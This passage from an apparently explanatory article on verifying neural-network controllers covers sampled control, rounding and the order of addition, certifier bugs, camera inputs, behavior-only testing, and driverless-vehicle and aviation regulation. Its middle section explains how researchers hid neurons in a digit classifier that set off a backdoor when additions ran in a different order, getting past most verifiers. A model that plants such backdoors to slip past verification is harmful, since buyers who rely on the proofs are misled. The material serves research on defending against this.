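| Updated continuously | 0.607 | No |
| Updated every 0.05 s and held | 0.599 | Yes |
| The same, but each command takes effect 0.05 s late | 0.616 | No |

Holding the command helps here because the controller computed it from an earlier, larger x, so it pushes slightly harder. Holding it too long makes the system unstable. With an update every 2.5 seconds, each step would multiply x by −1.5, so x would grow in magnitude without bound, although the continuous controller brings it to zero. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the pendulum disagreement to immrax's assumption of continuous feedback, not to an error in any tool.

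The table's last row matters in practice because real controllers need time to read sensors and compute. The proofs also depend on the model's physical constants. The pendulum benchmark sets gravity to 1 and friction to zero. If its units are metres and seconds, gravity on Earth would pull the same pendulum away from upright about ten times as strongly, so the proofs wouldn't apply to it there.

A verifier can allow for some mismatch between the model and the real system by adding an uncertain term to the equations. For example, ARCH-COMP's simple car problem adds an error of up to 0.0001 to the car's acceleration. A proof that lets this error vary freely over time applies to any car whose acceleration stays within 0.0001 of the model's. The JuliaReach proof treats the error as an unknown constant, so it covers a steady error but not one that changes during the run. A larger allowance covers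 more real cars, but it widens the reachable sets and makes the proof harder to complete.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In the usual double-precision format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so a computer working from left to right evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. In single precision, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on different machines, or even on different runs.

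Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretically sound verifiers, which bound the network's output in exact arithmetic, from practically sound ones, which bound every output the deployed network could compute. Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues prove that this makes interval bounds theoretically sound, but not practically sound if the deployed network might add its numbers in a different order.

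For instance, suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³. The result is 512, the exact answer, and a verifier that follows the same order computes the interval [512, 512]. If the deployed network instead starts with 2⁵³, adds the ones, and then subtracts 2⁵³, rounding discards each 1 and the result is 0.

Szász and colleagues hid neurons of this kind in a classifier of handwritten digits. An unexpected sum activates a backdoor that changes its answers. The classifier was right on 98.11% of test images with the backdoor inactive and on 0.11% with it active. One version, run in the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

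They then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 images. The verifiers included β-CROWN, one of the methods used in the competition winner α,β-CROWN.

| What activates the backdoor | Configurations that detected it, of 10 |
|---|---|
| A different numerical precision from the verifier's | 0 |
| A different order of addition, easy version | 10 |
| A different order of addition, harder version | 4 |
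| A different order of addition, hardest version | 0 |

Szász and colleagues consider the four successes on the harder version accidental, because the theory does not guarantee them. The hardest version did not activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, so its danger remains hypothetical. A practically sound verifier would still have to rule it out.

Somebody has to plant these neurons deliberately, so a network that engineers train themselves is unlikely to contain one. A requirement proved with a wide margin would probably still hold despite ordinary rounding. The risk is greater for a company that buys or downloads a network and relies on a verifier to show that it is safe.

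Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because the deployed network would still round. Interval bounds become practically sound if the deployed computer always uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition, and the verifier copies all three. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that this is NP-hard, and they prove that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find it. They don't offer a practically sound verifier, but mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible alternative.

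### Errors in the certifier's own code

A certifier is also a program and can have bugs. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the earlier Lipschitz-based program that wrongly certified thousands of digit images.

- A mistake in the code made the Lipschitz constants far too small for networks with small weights. An attacker could use this to publish a network that appears much more robust than it is.
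- The program certified any output in which all the scores were equal. With tied scores, the winning class has no lead at all, so even a tiny change can alter the answer. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs that produce such ties in three image classifiers, and the program certified them for input changes of any size.
- For networks with extremely small weights, rounding produced constants of exactly zero, which would mean that no change to the input can affect the output.

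Some certifiers are unsound even without bugs. They often estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer's matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. If the layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the true constant is 2. Starting from the vector (0.1, 1), the first estimate is only 1.01, and later estimates rise towards 2, so a certifier that stops early uses a constant that is too small.

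Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. The specification covers every input that produces a given list of scores. If the program certifies those scores, no input change within the stated limit can alter the winning class. The program uses fractions of unlimited precision, so rounding cannot affect its own calculations.

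This rules out all three flaws, but Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain, partly because the specification describes the network in exact arithmetic, while a deployed network usually computes its scores with rounding. The program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and it certifies robustness, not temporal formulas.

They cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. They therefore chose the Lipschitz method partly because its check is short, and they think verifying the code of many tools that are more complex would take a prohibitive amount of effort.

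### What counts as a valid camera image?

A camera-based controller receives thousands of pixel values, and no known formula describes which combinations of them form images of real scenes. Image classifiers have the same problem. A proof covering all combinations would have to hold for inputs that are mostly noise, while a proof covering only small changes to recorded images would miss most real scenes.

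Parameshwaran and Wang replace the missing formula with a learned image generator. They train an autoencoder, which consists of two networks, on camera images from a driving simulator. The encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Group the compressed images by the recorded action, such as steering left, and enclose each group in a region with flat sides.
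2. Attach the decoder to the front of the controller. The result is a single network that takes a short list of numbers and returns a steering command.
3. Use α,β-CROWN to check that every point in the "left" region, for example, produces a command to steer left.

To cover poor conditions, Parameshwaran and Wang also train the autoencoder on images with altered brightness, rotation, shifts and motion blur.

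The proof applies only to images that the decoder can produce. A real photograph usually differs somewhat from its reconstruction, and the controller may react differently to the two. To extend the proof to photographs, engineers would have to bound this difference and prove that the controller tolerates it. The proof also covers only one pass through the controller. Because no plant connects one image to the next, "always" in the formula means "for every image in the region", not "at every moment of the drive".

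In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) verify behavior over time using recorded pairs of a state and the state that followed it, without needing the plant's equations. A state can include sensor readings, such as a robot's lidar measurements alongside its position. The usual approach divides the state space into cells and works out which cells can follow which. With 26 dimensions, cutting each one in half gives 67 million cells, so Reed and colleagues compress the states first.

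Compression can merge states that behave differently. Suppose the encoder keeps only the sum x + y, and the system doubles x at each step while leaving y unchanged. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a sum of 1, but the first moves to a sum of 2 and the second stays at 1. A verifier that assumes each compressed state has only one successor could miss a dangerous one.

Reed and colleagues therefore estimate a set of possible successors from the data, with a proven bound on the error, and link each cell to every cell that might come next. If every path from a cell reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell, every original state that the encoder maps to that cell also reaches the goal safely. Unlike the image-generator method's guarantee, this one does not depend on how accurate the decoder is. They demonstrate the method on a 26-dimensional system with a neural controller.

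The method assumes that the recordings contain the complete state without noise, and that engineers know a limit on how sharply the system's behavior can vary. If they set this limit too low, the error bound may be wrong. These assumptions are hard to meet with real lidar, because its readings are noisy and jump when a beam slips past the edge of an obstacle.

### When a regulator sees only behavior

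A regulator may have neither the network's weights nor a model of the plant. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that needs only recorded runs. The regulator writes safety rules as STL formulas and computes each run's STL margin. For each rule, the regulator then calculates the sum of the margins, the lowest margin, and the average margin among the runs that violate the rule. For five runs with margins of 6, 4, 3, −1 and −5, these are 7, −5 and −3. A regulator who looked only at the positive sum would miss the two violations. The designer uses the results to adjust the training rewards and retrain the controller.

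Sakano and colleagues tried this on a driver in the video game Mario Kart and on a small wheeled robot, with six rules in total. Retraining raised the rate at which runs satisfied the rules by 43.8% on average. The sum of the margins improved for all six rules, but the lowest margin and the average violation improved for only three. A retrained controller can therefore break a rule less often even though its violations are no less severe.

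Like any set of test runs, these recordings provide evidence but not proof. In the racing game, the regulator had 100 runs on the same track under the same conditions, and the runs differed only because the controller chooses its actions partly at random. Even 100 successes would not have ruled out a substantial failure rate, since a controller that fails in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 100 in a row. Sakano and colleagues state that their method does not address coverage or rare events. Conformal prediction can turn recorded runs into a statistical guarantee, but only for new runs drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

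The computer used for testing can also affect the result. The backdoored digit classifier would pass a test that fed it ten images at a time and then fail in a product that processed them one by one.

Runs recorded on the deployed system reflect its real plant, rounding and sensor readings, so they can reveal mismatches between the model and the system that a proof about the model would miss. Sakano and colleagues also tested the physical robot, a TurtleBot3, and found that retraining improved compliance with the smooth-navigation rule by 27%.

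### What authorities currently ask for

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless vehicles. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. After deployment, they must keep monitoring and reporting performance, and each vehicle must record safety data.

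Manufacturers must also document a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system can drive safely. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and real-world tests as the means of validation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the draft rules relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A proof about a controller could be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but the manufacturer would still have to justify the plant model used in the proof, much as it has to justify a simulator.

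The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for learned components. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning will follow later. The first proposal therefore leaves out controllers trained by trial and error, including those in ARCH-COMP's docking and navigation problems. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and invited comments until August.

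In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions for applicants, including how they verify robustness, whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect changes in the data after deployment. Authorities should also ask what they can review directly and what needs independent assessment. The answer determines whether they can examine a proof or only observe the system's behavior.

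EASA has studied formal proofs as a source of such evidence. It worked with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace to apply formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) concludes that these methods can help assess robustness and intended behavior, but that the tools need further development to handle larger models.

### Does a conditional proof still help?

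Even with so many conditions attached, a proof offers more than a good set of tests because it narrows down where a failure can come from. The cruise control proofs cover every starting state in the stated ranges. If a real car starts within those ranges and still breaks the five-second distance rule, at least one other condition must have failed. Perhaps the car in front braked harder than the model assumes, a sensor misread the distance, the computer rounded differently, or the verifier had a bug. Engineers no longer have to suspect that the network, as modelled, mishandles some combination of speed and distance that nobody tested.

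The car can also check some conditions while it drives. At each control step, a program could compute the set of positions that the model allows for both cars 0.1 seconds later. A measurement outside that set would show that the model or a sensor is wrong, and the car could switch to a simpler fallback controller, perhaps before it breaks the distance rule. After an accident, the recordings that the UN regulations require could help investigators find which condition failed.

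Other conditions are harder to monitor. An autoencoder can flag a camera image that it reconstructs badly, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the controller responds similarly to the original image and the reconstruction. Engineers can also overlook a condition. For example, the pendulum proofs assume that every command takes effect without delay, but this assumption isn't written in the formula.
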